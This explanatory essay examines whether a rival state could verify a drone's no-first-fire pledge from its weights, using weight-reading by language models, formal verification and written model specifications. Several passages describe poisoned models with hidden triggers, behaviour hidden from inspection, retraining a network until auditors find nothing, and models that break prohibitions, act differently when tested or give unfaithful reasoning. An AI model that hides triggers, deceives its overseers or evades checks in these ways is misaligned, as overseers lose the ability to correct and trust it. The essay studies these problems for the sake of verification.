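B does not know what makes them fire, and the evidence that the weights would reveal this is thin. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a study from the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) first repeated the original test. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game 12 times out of 12, and fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. The team then trained networks on three further games, two of which it had invented. Astra recovered the layout of the board every time but missed most of the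 rules, which are the kind of thing someone auditing a weapon would need to get right. In Whac-A-Mole it found the nine holes, but it described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it and the whacking action as one the player avoids. In a game where a spaceship shoots at a falling asteroid, it never identified the ship as the source of the bullets. It worked out in only one of three runs that a player stuck on the middle row was using "up" and "down" to shoot.

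### Predicting an action

The best evidence that a language model can follow a network's calculation comes from *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026). Crayton's networks play repeated games in which each side picks one of two actions every round, much as A and B choose between holding fire and shooting. Each network sees only the opponent's last move and a signal that marks the first round, so anything it remembers must be held in its 32 units, which feed back into one another. Each network has 1,218 weights in all.

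Every network implements a known state machine, a small program that is always in one of a few states, takes a fixed action in each, and moves to the next state according to what the opponent did. Tit for tat, for example, needs only two states:

| State | Action | Next state if B held fire | Next state if B shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Hold fire | Calm | Hostile |
| Hostile | Shoot | Calm | Hostile |

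Crayton encoded such machines in weights in three ways. In the plain version, a compiler wrote the weights, and the machine's structure is visible in them. The obfuscated version computes the same function but reorders the units, adds useless ones and rescales the weights, for example by doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it. In the trained version, the weights came from ordinary training on examples of the machine's play. A mid-size open model from DeepSeek was the reader, with no tools and one reply per question.

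In one reading task, which used no trained networks, the model had to list the network's action after each of the fifteen possible histories of zero to three rounds. Random guessing would get all fifteen right once in 32,768 tries. The model got them all right in 34 of 36 replies, and in the other two it gave the right actions shifted by one place. In the other reading task, the model had to write down the network's state machine. It did so correctly in 62 of 66 replies, including all 18 about trained networks.

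These answers are stronger evidence than a correct game title because they could be checked without anyone's judgement. With two possible moves per round, there are only 2,047 opponent histories of up to ten rounds, so Crayton could run each submitted machine against the network on all of them. A machine could in principle match the network for ten rounds by luck, so Crayton also compared each one with the program that the network was built or trained to implement. In 61 of the 62 cases, the two were identical except for how their states were numbered.

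The model did much worse at finding faults. Crayton took networks that played well and changed the action in one state, which meant altering two of the 1,218 numbers. The model had to say which sequence of moves first exposes the error, and to correct the weights. Here too the grading was exact, because the value of a policy is a finite calculation:

V = Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − δ) Σₜ δᵗ A(aₜ, oₜ)

In this formula, pᵢ is the probability of meeting opponent type i, A(aₜ, oₜ) is the payoff from the two moves in round t, and δ is the chance of another round, set at 0.9. The opponents are small machines too, so the best possible value can also be computed, and a repair counts only if it comes within a billionth of that value. The model repaired the network in 4 of 18 replies and located the fault in 5. It typically changed one number when repairing the planted fault required changing two. The phrase "changed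 in one output" caused part of the trouble, but clearer wording did not raise the success rate.

The model missed the bad state in 13 of 18 replies. This is odd at first sight, because the same model could recover a network's program and, in a separate task, found the best policy in 20 of 20 cases when it could state the answer as a machine. Locating the fault should only require comparing the program with the best policy. B's task would be easier in one respect, since B knows which action is forbidden and need not work out the best one. Even so, the result matters to B, which should worry about a drone that behaves well in every state but one.

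Ahmed saw no sign of the step-by-step tracing that Crayton's results require. By its own accounts, the model read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle, and in one reply it said it had not followed the features through to the outputs. The two findings are compatible because Ahmed's networks are a hundred times larger, and multiplying out 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader in a single reply. Ahmed proposes testing this directly by giving the model one concrete input and asking for the exact output. Crayton's list of fifteen actions comes close to that test, and the model passes at 1,218 weights. Readers trained for the task and able to run code may get further. Ahmed cites a system called Weight Oracles that reached up to 99 percent accuracy when simulating small transformers, the type of network behind language models.

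Predicting single actions by reading the weights has little practical value for B, because anyone who holds the weights can run them and see what the network does. Crayton's result matters more for the recovered programs.

### Ruling out an action

Anyone who has the table for tit for tat can see, without further predictions, that it never fires unprovoked in a game of any length. The only state that shoots is the hostile one, and only a shot by B leads into it. If A's drones ran on a network like Crayton's, B could verify the pledge from the weights by recovering the program and then checking every state. Weights can therefore reveal conduct in some cases.

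Both steps depend on conditions that don't hold for a drone. Crayton used a network only if it matched its target machine on every history up to a set length, and dropped the two largest machines from the trained group because training never produced an exact match. So each network was known to contain a small program before the model examined it. There is no such guarantee for a network trained on camera images and radar.

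The recovered program must also be right, and four in 66 were not. Crayton could tell which by running through the histories, but a drone that chooses ten times a second gets through ten rounds in one second. Over a minute it makes 600 choices, and even if B had only two possible moves each time, there would be about 10^180 histories, too many to check. A network that held fire throughout the tested rounds and shot without provocation in the next one would pass. Exhaustive checking works for small games. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) verified six game-playing networks on every position they could reach, but the largest set had 104,399 positions, fewer than a drone could encounter at sea.

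Goworek and colleagues tested a case closer to B's fear, a network that behaves normally until something triggers it. They trained language models of 190 million weights and poisoned some of them so that a certain keyword made them write gibberish. Astra received the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one as text files and had to identify the poisoned one without running any code. When the team mixed the poisoned data in throughout training, Astra chose correctly in all ten runs. When they added it at the end, Astra chose correctly in seven of ten, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. Astra never found the keyword. In the easier case it mistook some rare tokens, probably from the gibberish, for the trigger, and in the harder one it mostly concluded that the model had learned to stop early.

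The team also tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Astra picked the malicious adapter out of a pair in 23 of 32 cases, which guessing would achieve about once in a hundred tries. But when the bad behaviour appeared only after a trigger, it got 13 of 32 at one setting and 17 of 32 at another. In all these tests, one of the two was known to be bad, and Astra could compare it with the other. B would have a single set of weights with no clean version to compare it with, and would not know whether there was anything to find.

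A more hopeful result concerns flattery. Takehi and colleagues had asked Astra which of two versions of a small language model always agrees with the user, and from the weights alone it failed four times out of four. Kundu's Claude succeeded six times out of six on new pairs made from the same base model. It could do arithmetic on the weights with code but could not run the models. It reasoned that a model which repeats the user's suggestion must contain parts that copy answer letters strongly, and it found such parts in one model of each pair. There were only three pairs, and Kundu notes that guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Still, Claude was looking for a specific disposition, as B would be. But copying a letter leaves a simple trace in the weights, and mistaking sunlight on a window for gunfire may not.

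Results on larger networks generally involve this kind of assistance. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, complained that Takehi and colleagues presented raw reading and code-assisted analysis as one ability. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, measured code-assisted analysis more systematically, with 42 tasks on networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights. Their software let the models calculate with the weights but blocked them from secretly running the network. On the reading tasks, the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, scored 0.93 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. Typical reading tasks were forms of naming, such as identifying the environment a network had trained in or the concept that further training had taught it. On the repair tasks, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.57, although it skipped four of the thirteen, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored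 0.40. All the scores are lower bounds, because any run flagged for a possible breach of the rules counts as zero until someone reviews it.

One group of WeightBench tasks asked models to judge from a network's weights whether a requested repair was possible. Some repairs were possible because the network had already learned the skill but something was blocking it, while others were impossible because the network had never learned the skill. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, which is what guessing gives, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26. This bears directly on military pledges. If a drone never fires first in tests, B would want to know whether it lacks that behaviour or has it in its weights behind a block that A could quickly remove.

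### What researchers can trace inside large models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' inner workings, usually run a network and try to identify the internal steps that produced its output, rather than starting from the weights alone. A prominent method for language models is Anthropic's circuit tracing, which *WASD* (2026) describes. Researchers first train simpler, more readable components to imitate parts of the model, and substitute them for the originals. They then run this replacement model on one prompt and work out how strongly each active component influenced the others and the final output. The result is an attribution graph, with a node for each component and an arrow for each influence. Researchers must still interpret the nodes, and *ADAG* (2026) notes that this takes much more work even after they have found the right circuit.

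The clearest successes are narrow. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a July 2026 review, highlights two. One is the induction head, a mechanism that continues repeated patterns, so that if B followed A earlier in a text, the model predicts B after the next A. The other is the circuit that lets a model finish "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave the keys to" with "Ann". According to the review, most detailed analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks. It also reports that swapping internal values between runs and watching the output change gives strong evidence about cause and effect but takes a lot of computation, while estimating influence from the slope of the output with respect to each internal value takes much less computation but is less reliable.

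*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026) illustrates what "less reliable" means. A slope measures the effect of a small change, so it can greatly understate the importance of a component whose effect is already at its maximum. If part of the drone's network is fully suppressing the decision to fire, changing it slightly makes no difference, and a method based on slopes may rank it as unimportant even though removing it would let the drone fire. The paper also describes its explanations as incomplete, because its graphs cannot reproduce the model's output without the original model. This is a useful standard for B to adopt, because an explanation from which B cannot compute the drone's action cannot rule out any action either.

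An analysis may find a pathway that contributes to a behaviour and miss others that also produce it, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey of interpretability for AI safety. B's engineers might locate the part of the network that releases the gun when it detects a shot, and satisfy themselves that it works, without knowing whether anything else releases the gun. The survey describes a clear gap between explanations of this kind and safety guarantees, and adds that analysis gets much harder as models grow and their behaviour extends over many steps. It describes these problems as open challenges and "not fundamental barriers".

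An attribution graph also covers only one prompt. It could help A explain why a drone fired, which would be valuable after an incident, but the pledge covers all future behaviour.

### Where the trend might lead

Optimists can point to how quickly models are improving. In the Turing Institute's tests, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, while Opus 5, from July 2026, read 28 of 29 networks correctly. One version of the open model Kimi got 6 of 12 games right, and the next got 11. As far as Goworek and colleagues can tell, nobody set out to build this skill, and deliberate training might improve it quickly. Interpretability is also becoming less laborious. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label components, which until now was slow manual work. Goworek and colleagues think this help would be worthwhile even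 if the models were no better at it than people, because current methods find millions of components, too many for any human team to inspect. Optimists can also point out that A's drones run on far smaller networks than a language model does.

Sceptics reply that the fast progress has been in naming. Hidden triggers come closest to what B needs to rule out, and on these the strongest reader could reliably pick out the poisoned model only in the easiest case. It never found a trigger or worked out what the trigger set off. Better readers would still face the same number of possible situations. They could avoid checking each one only if the network contained a rule compact enough to state, and nobody knows how often trained policies do. A can also buy access to the same language models, show them its weights before disclosure, and retrain the network until they find nothing suspicious. Researchers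 chose or built the networks in these studies to learn whether the models could read them, while a state with something to hide would try to use a network they could not read.

On present evidence, the sceptics are right that reading the weights cannot confirm the pledge. Nobody has ruled out an action this way for a trained network with inputs anything like a drone's. But reading the weights can still help refute a pledge, because a single series of peaceful observations that leads the network to fire is enough. A language model that went through A's weights might identify a unit that seems to respond to a bright flash without any sound. It might well be wrong, as these models often are, but B's engineers could check by giving the network a silent flash and seeing whether it fires. The test would take a few minutes and could expose a fault that A itself may not have known about.

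## What can a rival find out by running the weights or proving things about them?

B's engineers can test A's network without understanding it. They can run the weights on their own computers, feed in invented sensor readings and look for a peaceful situation that makes it fire. But they cannot try every combination of readings. Just twenty readings with ten possible levels each give 10^20 combinations, which would take about 3,200 years to test at a billion per second. A real drone has far more readings and may also have a memory of earlier ones.

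Trying every possible input works when the inputs are few and coarse. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks received them, to limit the number of possible inputs. Then they worked backwards from every possible collision to see whether any flight could lead to it. For an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved that the rounded system always avoids an intruder that flies straight. Because the method only runs the networks, it works for networks of any size or design.

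The proof holds only for the version that rounds. A could build the same rounding into its drones, probably with a small loss in performance, and B could then check every case. But rounding would not help with a camera, because even a ten-by-ten image of black or white pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30, which is too many to check.

### Letting the weights guide the search

With the weights, B can do much better than try situations blindly. Training adjusts the weights by their slopes, and B can do the same with the sensor readings, keeping the weights fixed and finding how fast the fire score rises with each reading. A program then moves all the readings a little in the direction that brings the drone closer to firing:

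new reading = old reading + step size × slope

If a step takes a reading outside the range that B counts as peaceful, the program moves the reading back to the edge of that range. Engineers call this projected gradient descent. Finding all the slopes takes only a few times as long as running the network once, even with thousands of readings.

A very small network shows how the search works and how it can fail. It has two readings, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

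first unit = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

second unit = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

fire score = first unit + second unit

ReLU is the usual name for the rule that replaces a negative total with zero. Suppose the drone fires if the score exceeds 0.9. B starts with x₁ at 0.6 and x₂ at 0.5, which gives a score of 0.1. At that point, the score rises with x₁ and falls with x₂, both at a rate of 1. With a step size of 0.1, the search moves to 0.7 and 0.4, then to 0.8 and 0.3. On the fifth step it reaches 1 and 0, where the score is 1 and the drone fires.

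If B had started with both readings at 0.5, both units would have output zero. Standard software would have reported every slope as zero, and the search would never have moved. Engineers therefore restart such searches from many starting points.

Once B has found a violation, anyone with the weights can check it without trusting B, by running the network on the same input. The annual competition for network verification tools relies on this kind of check. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies an input that produces it, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A could still object that no real encounter would produce the sensor readings in B's input, for instance if the radar shows a ship that the camera doesn't. The search would also show B how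 to fool the drones in a battle, which A has to count as a disadvantage of handing over the weights.

A failed search proves much less, especially if someone has tried to hide a violation. One competitor, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that uses gradient search to look for violations before attempting a simple proof. On 1,080 problems about small networks that classify sentences, it found all 662 violations. Another set of 60 problems, SoundnessBench, includes violations that its designers planted to be hard for such a search to find. SuperSimple found none of these, while the best tool found 45. If A is honest but has made a mistake, a thorough search will probably reveal it.

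### Proving that no violation exists

Now suppose the small network fires only if the score exceeds 1.5. The search fails from every starting point, but B cannot confirm this by trying them all, because there are infinitely many. Formal verification covers them all at once by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers.

The simplest version uses intervals. Both readings lie between 0 and 1, so x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and the first unit passes on a value between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second unit, so the score lies between 0 and 2. This range includes scores above 1.5, so B has not yet ruled them out. The bound is too loose because the calculation ignores that both units depend on the same readings. They could both pass on 1 only if each reading were larger than the other, which is impossible.

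B can fix this by splitting the problem according to the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit passes on zero and the score is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ is smaller than x₂, the first unit passes on zero and the score is x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

The score therefore never exceeds 1, and the drone never fires. Two short calculations have covered infinitely many situations.

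A unit is undecided if its total could be either positive or negative within the range under study. With k undecided units, there are up to 2^k cases to check, which is about 2 × 10^90 when k is 300.

Modern tools avoid much of the splitting by using better bounds. They enclose each undecided unit between straight lines. If a total z lies between −1 and 1, for example, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Adding this upper limit for both units gives

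(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The readings cancel out, which proves the limit of 1 without splitting the problem. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts such lines to make the bounds as tight as it can, and splits the problem if the bounds are still inconclusive.

No method is likely to be quick for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. This means that a violation is easy to confirm once found, but no algorithm can settle every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is just as hard for one-layer networks and simple properties, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies a step missing from an earlier proof.

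The problem is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. The 2026 competition included 100 such networks, each built to have a violation exactly when its puzzle had a solution. The best tools solved all 100, so a problem that is hard in the worst case can be manageable in many actual cases. But B can't know in advance that A's network will be one of the manageable cases.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

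The aircraft system that Bak and Tran studied, ACAS Xu, has been the standard test for verifiers since 2017. Its designers first stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks to replace the table, and together these take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units and takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The network scores five actions, carrying on or turning weakly or strongly to either side.

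Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that these tests could not rule out faults between the tested points. They wrote ten properties as ranges of inputs and outputs and checked them with a new algorithm. They proved that, within the ranges they specified, 42 networks never advise carrying on when another aircraft is directly ahead. They also found an input on which one network contradicted the original table. The algorithm ran out of time before deciding one property. Another, about distant and slow aircraft, took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the algorithm did not finish on the other four.

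Nine years later, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year. The 25 sets of problems covered properties such as resistance to small input changes and safety constraints. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, so B could probably obtain a good verifier without a large programme of its own.

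The table shows the results that Ladner and colleagues reported for α,β-CROWN, which won in both years, on some of the 2026 problems. A tool settles a problem by proving the property or finding a violation.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice across ranges of five inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state, with two to six inputs | 12 of 12 |
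| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to one image | 123 of 200 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label after limited changes to one image | 18 of 18 |

A's drones may well have fewer weights than VGGNet16's 138 million, so size alone may not prevent B from proving things about them. But each VGGNet16 proof covers only images very close to one photograph. Such a proof still covers far more images than anyone could run through the network. The vision transformers take 3,072 input values, and if each may move up or down by one brightness level, a single proof can cover more than 10^1,465 images, though they all look the same to a person. The proofs that cover every state of a system are for networks with only a handful of inputs. Proving A's pledge would mean covering every peaceful scene at sea for a network with a camera's thousands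 of inputs, and none of these results comes close to that.

The task becomes even larger if a drone has memory, because one way to verify its behaviour over time is to treat each moment as another copy of the network, linked to the copy before. Covering one minute at ten choices a second takes 600 copies, so even a network as small as those in ACAS Xu, with 300 units, would grow to 180,000. Katz and colleagues linked two copies for one type of property and could prove it only for small networks. The competition's file format could not express properties of several linked copies until 2026.

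B also has to trust the verifier. A violation comes with an input that anyone can check, but the competition doesn't require a checkable proof when a tool reports that a property holds. The fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid violation. On the vision transformers, a lower-ranked tool called ACT reported that it had proved all 200 properties, while the winner proved 123. Nobody found a violation to contradict ACT, but the designers of those problems had removed the images for which their own search found violations, and they warn that the set may not expose faulty verifiers. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, and B would want one before relying on a report that a property holds.

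### From a proven score to a drone's action

Even a correct proof about scores says little about firing until B knows how the software chooses an action. If it always takes the highest score, B needs a proof that the fire score is never the highest. If it draws actions at random, B needs to prove a margin. Suppose that in peaceful situations the fire score is always at least g below the top score. The chance of firing in any one choice is then at most

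e^(−g/T)

where T is the temperature. With g at 2 and T at 0.25, this gives the one in 3,000 from the earlier example. To keep the chance of any shot below one in a million over five minutes, or 3,000 choices, g would have to be about 22 times T.

To rely on a proof about A's network, B needs to know A's hardware configuration as well as the weights. Verifiers usually reason about an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers, but a real chip rounds its results and may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a guarantee about the ideal network need not hold for the deployed one. Someone who knows the hardware can exploit the difference, and all the verifiers they tested passed networks that misbehaved in use. A proof that ignores the configuration therefore leaves A room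 to cheat.

### Sensor readings and events at sea

B's search and B's proof both need a list of peaceful sensor readings, but A's pledge is about events in the world. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this difference the embedding gap. In the systems it describes, one step turns a situation into numbers, the network turns these into other numbers, and a further step turns the result into something the rest of the software can use. A network verifier covers only the network. Engineers have to show separately that the numbers mean what the property assumes, and that the rest of the software behaves properly if the network does. *Vehicle* (2024) presents a tool that lets engineers state the property in terms of the real problem and connects the proof about the network to a proof about the surrounding program.

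The translation is easy for ACAS Xu because "directly ahead and approaching" corresponds to ranges of distance, angle and speed. But no such ranges describe every camera image in which nobody has fired. If B's list of images is too broad, it will include images that no camera could take, and the search will return violations that could never happen. If the list is too narrow, the proof will leave out real scenes, perhaps including the one with sunlight on a wheelhouse window.

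The drone's sensors can't distinguish some situations. A shot that misses in fog, while the drone's engine drowns out the bang, might produce the same readings as no shot. The network has to treat the two alike, so it will either ignore a real attack or risk firing on a peaceful ship. A proof can't remove that choice, so A and B would have to agree on which readings count as being fired upon.

Researchers have partly worked around the problem by using a second network to generate the images. In one set of competition problems, a network takes the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces an image of the road. Another network estimates the distance from the image. A verifier treats the two as one network and checks that the estimate is close to the original distance. The best tools settled 20 of 21 of these problems. A and B could do the same with sea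 scenes, using "a shot has been fired" as one of the inputs. The proof would cover every scene that the image-generating network can produce but no others, so the two states would have to argue about whether it can produce everything that happens in the disputed waters.

Even a perfectly translated property may miss a collision if it covers only single decisions, as each property checked by Katz and colleagues did, because a collision results from a series of decisions. Bak and Tran looked at whole flights of the original ACAS Xu networks, without rounding, and usually found a collision in under a minute, assuming perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flew straight. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster one behind it, and the networks turned it back into the other's path. Random testing would rarely have found these flights. When the two aircraft were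 also closing in height, it took an average of about 20 million simulated flights to produce one collision.

A's drones could fail in a similar way without breaking the pledge. Even if B proved that they never fire first, they might approach ships so fast and so closely that a frightened captain shoots, and the pledge would then allow them to shoot back. B would want proofs about how the drones manoeuvre as well as when they fire.

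### If A has something to hide

Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a network can in some cases hide behaviour in it that no efficient inspection will find. B has to allow for this when it decides how much a clean result is worth. Let p be the probability B gives to a fault before the search, and d the chance that the search would find the fault if there is one. After a search that finds nothing, the probability becomes

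p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 20 percent. If any fault would be an honest mistake, and the search finds 95 percent of such mistakes, a clean result lowers the probability of a fault to about 1 percent. If A would have hidden any such behaviour so well that d is zero, the probability stays at 20 percent, however long B searches. B can therefore become confident that A's engineers have not made a mistake while learning almost nothing about whether A is cheating. The same formula applies when B uses a language model to inspect the weights and it finds nothing suspicious.

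A completed proof is stronger evidence than running the network, because it covers every input in its range, including any secret trigger. Such proofs are compatible with the cryptographers' result, which implies only that efficient verifiers will fail to reach an answer for some networks. But verifiers often fail on networks without secret triggers too. Ladner and colleagues describe a trial in which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems and ran out of time on 5 percent of them, even though the networks were image classifiers whose training was meant to make proofs easier. A state can also make a network harder to verify without changing what it does. One set of competition problems includes networks altered in this way, though the two best tools solved them all.

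B could treat an unfinished proof as a failure and leave A to produce a network that a verifier can handle. Some training methods make networks easier to verify, but they can also make them less capable. In that trial, the classifiers that had to withstand small changes to an image labelled about 84 percent of a standard set of test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct label would survive such changes for 60 to 66 percent of the set. For classifiers that had to withstand changes four times as large, the figures fell to about 57 percent and 35 percent. A might accept such a loss in a small network that decides when to fire from a few measured quantities, but it would be far more reluctant to do so in the network that has to recognise a warship through a camera.

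## How far does a written specification describe the system that runs?

Every search or proof that B runs on A's network tests it against a written property. A can supply such properties by publishing a specification. AI companies already do this for their language models. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe in ordinary English how each company intends its models to behave. A's specification might state the pledge in one sentence: "The drone fires only if fired upon." How much B's officers would learn about the drones from reading it depends on how the text affected the network and on what the network does in cases the text leaves open.

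### How a text gets into a network

A developer can use the specification during training. In one common arrangement, the model under training answers a question, a second model scores the answer against the relevant passage, and the developer trains the first model on that score. The developer can also have a model write thousands of answers that fit the specification and use them as training examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues add an earlier stage, in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its specification. They report that two models can then go through identical fine-tuning, the last stage of training, and still generalise from it differently. B could therefore read the specification and every fine-tuning example without knowing how the network extends them to new cases.

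The developer can also, or instead, place the text among the instructions that a language model receives before each request. The text is then part of the configuration, and anyone with the right access can change it in a minute. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that xAI's chatbot Grok made frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025 after an unauthorised change to these instructions. Chan adds that developers usually write specifications for human readers, and that the model may have no access to the document when it runs.

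A written specification used in training influences the weights. If the specification is supplied at run time, the network processes it as numbers along with its other input, and the weights determine what effect it has. In both cases the network computes the action, not the text. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes Claude's constitution as a crucial part of training, but acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to it.

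A's drones take sensor readings as input, not text, so their specification can affect them only through training, using a scoring rule such as the hundred-point penalty for unprovoked fire. The simulator can apply the rule without error because it records every shot, but the network has to rely on its sensor readings alone. The pledge can change meaning when an engineer writes it as a rule, and again when training turns the rule into weights.

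### An agent that checks its plans against a treaty

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, would give the text a more active part. They propose that states build AI agents that carry out their government's instructions except where this would breach a designated treaty. The simplest way to build one today, they suggest, is with a reasoning model, a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Before accepting a goal or taking an action, the agent would go through a loop:

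1. It looks for treaty problems in the goal or in the steps it plans to take.
2. It finds the provision that the plan might breach and works through the plausible readings.
3. If the treaty text leaves the matter unclear, it may consult other rules of international law, or the rulings of an arbitration body attached to the treaty, and rank the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the plan is to be a breach and compares this with the level of legal risk that the treaty allows.
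5. If the risk is too high, it refuses. Otherwise it goes ahead, or moves on to weigh other costs and benefits.

Suppose A's command uses such an agent to direct its drones. One of B's frigates has locked its fire-control radar onto a drone, and an officer tells the agent to clear the drone to fire. The agent finds the clause about being fired upon, finds no ruling on whether a radar lock counts, and estimates a 70 percent chance of a breach. If the treaty allows at most 5 percent, the agent refuses. But that estimate comes from the weights, and Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that slightly rewording a question can change a model's answer. If the officer had described the lock as "an attack in progress", the estimate might have been 4 percent.

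A drone that chooses an action ten times a second cannot complete a legal analysis before each one. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could save time by fully analysing only the doubtful cases, or by looking up the reasoning of other agents in similar situations. Even so, this loop of legal reasoning would suit the agent that gives the drones their orders, but would not cover the network that decides whether to fire in the next tenth of a second.

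A treaty-following agent would appeal to A mainly for political reasons. An agent loyal to A but indifferent to law might break the pledge on its own initiative because it calculates that A would benefit. B couldn't distinguish this from a secret order and would probably assume A had given one, so even a sincere government would find it hard to make believable promises. A treaty-following agent would remove that suspicion and reduce B's need to inspect A's bases. The objection that AI lacks legal skill is also weaker than it used to be. In the 2025 edition of the Jessup moot court, an international law competition, anonymous submissions written by AI received average to superior marks, though judges found their substantive analysis weak. Models have become much more capable since.

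According to Maas and Olasunkanmi, a greater difficulty is that training does not reliably produce an agent that obeys a text. Models have broken clear prohibitions that stood in the way of their main goal, and some behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Another difficulty is that the reasoning an agent writes down may not be what produced its decision. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding. The models described the correct method for finding such rules, but further questioning showed that they had drawn on sources the method doesn't allow, such as reports by non-profit organisations.

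For an agent serving A, this error would tend to favour A. Training on human approval encourages models to give answers their users like, so the agent may prefer strained readings, or assume unlikely facts, when these permit what the officer wants. Some kinds of problem discourage this because a false step makes the answer wrong, but in law, as Maas and Olasunkanmi observe, a fudged premise often makes a conclusion easier to reach.

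They also describe a pragmatic alternative. The two states could ignore the agent's stated reasons and stress-test it until both accept its readings, much as people assess a judge by the consistency of the rulings. B would then be relying on the tests instead of the text. It would also have to check that A's agents run with the agreed treaty and instructions, and continue to do so after the tests end. Chan mentions one possible tool, hardware that signs a statement that the instructions in use match the published ones, though this would perhaps reduce performance.

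### A signal or a guarantee

Patell and Guest propose something similar for American AI. The United States has pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty in documents such as the UN Charter, and they suggest writing the same principle into the specifications of its AI systems. They say this could signal that the country means to go on valuing sovereignty, even if its officials could get around the specification fairly easily. It could also serve as a foreclosure guarantee, which would make every American system always refuse to help overpower another country.

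The signal and the guarantee need very different support. Rules that make the passage hard to remove strengthen the signal. State A could require a vote in parliament before anyone changes the sentence about firing. The guarantee needs reliable refusals, which developers cannot yet train, and it would have to cover future systems too. Since AI already helps to develop new AI, Patell and Guest consider a chain in which each system refuses to help build a successor without the same guarantee. They expect this to be extremely hard and dangerous, because developers would have to suppress their ability to correct a system's goals, and the same technique could make bad principles permanent.

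With today's training methods, A's specification can only be a signal. It is a weak one if A can publish it without giving anything up and rewrite it in secret.

### How closely models follow their specifications

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) carried out the first systematic audit of models against their developers' own texts. They took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had a language model write test questions, kept 20 for each statement, and put them to 16 models from six developers. For the main result, a developer's model answered the questions and then judged whether its own answers followed the statement. This standard is deliberately low, since a company's model should at least judge its own answers to be consistent with the company's text. The measure, called three-way consistency because it compares the text, the answers and the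 model's verdict, was about 82 percent for Anthropic, 76 percent for OpenAI and 64 percent for Google.

These percentages don't give the failure rate in ordinary use, because the audit chose questions that would draw out both good and bad answers. The figure for Google is the least informative because it is based on rules for Sparrow, an older chatbot, and Chan notes that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google DeepMind's models.

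A low score can also result from the specification's wording. One statement in OpenAI's document required the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and add a disclaimer about its lack of expertise. Faced with an emergency, several models explained how to perform CPR. The judges marked these answers as violations because the advice was not generic, even though it would have helped the victim. Similarly, an observer who applied "fires only if fired upon" literally would record a breach if one of A's drones shot at a drifting mine in the path of B's ferry.

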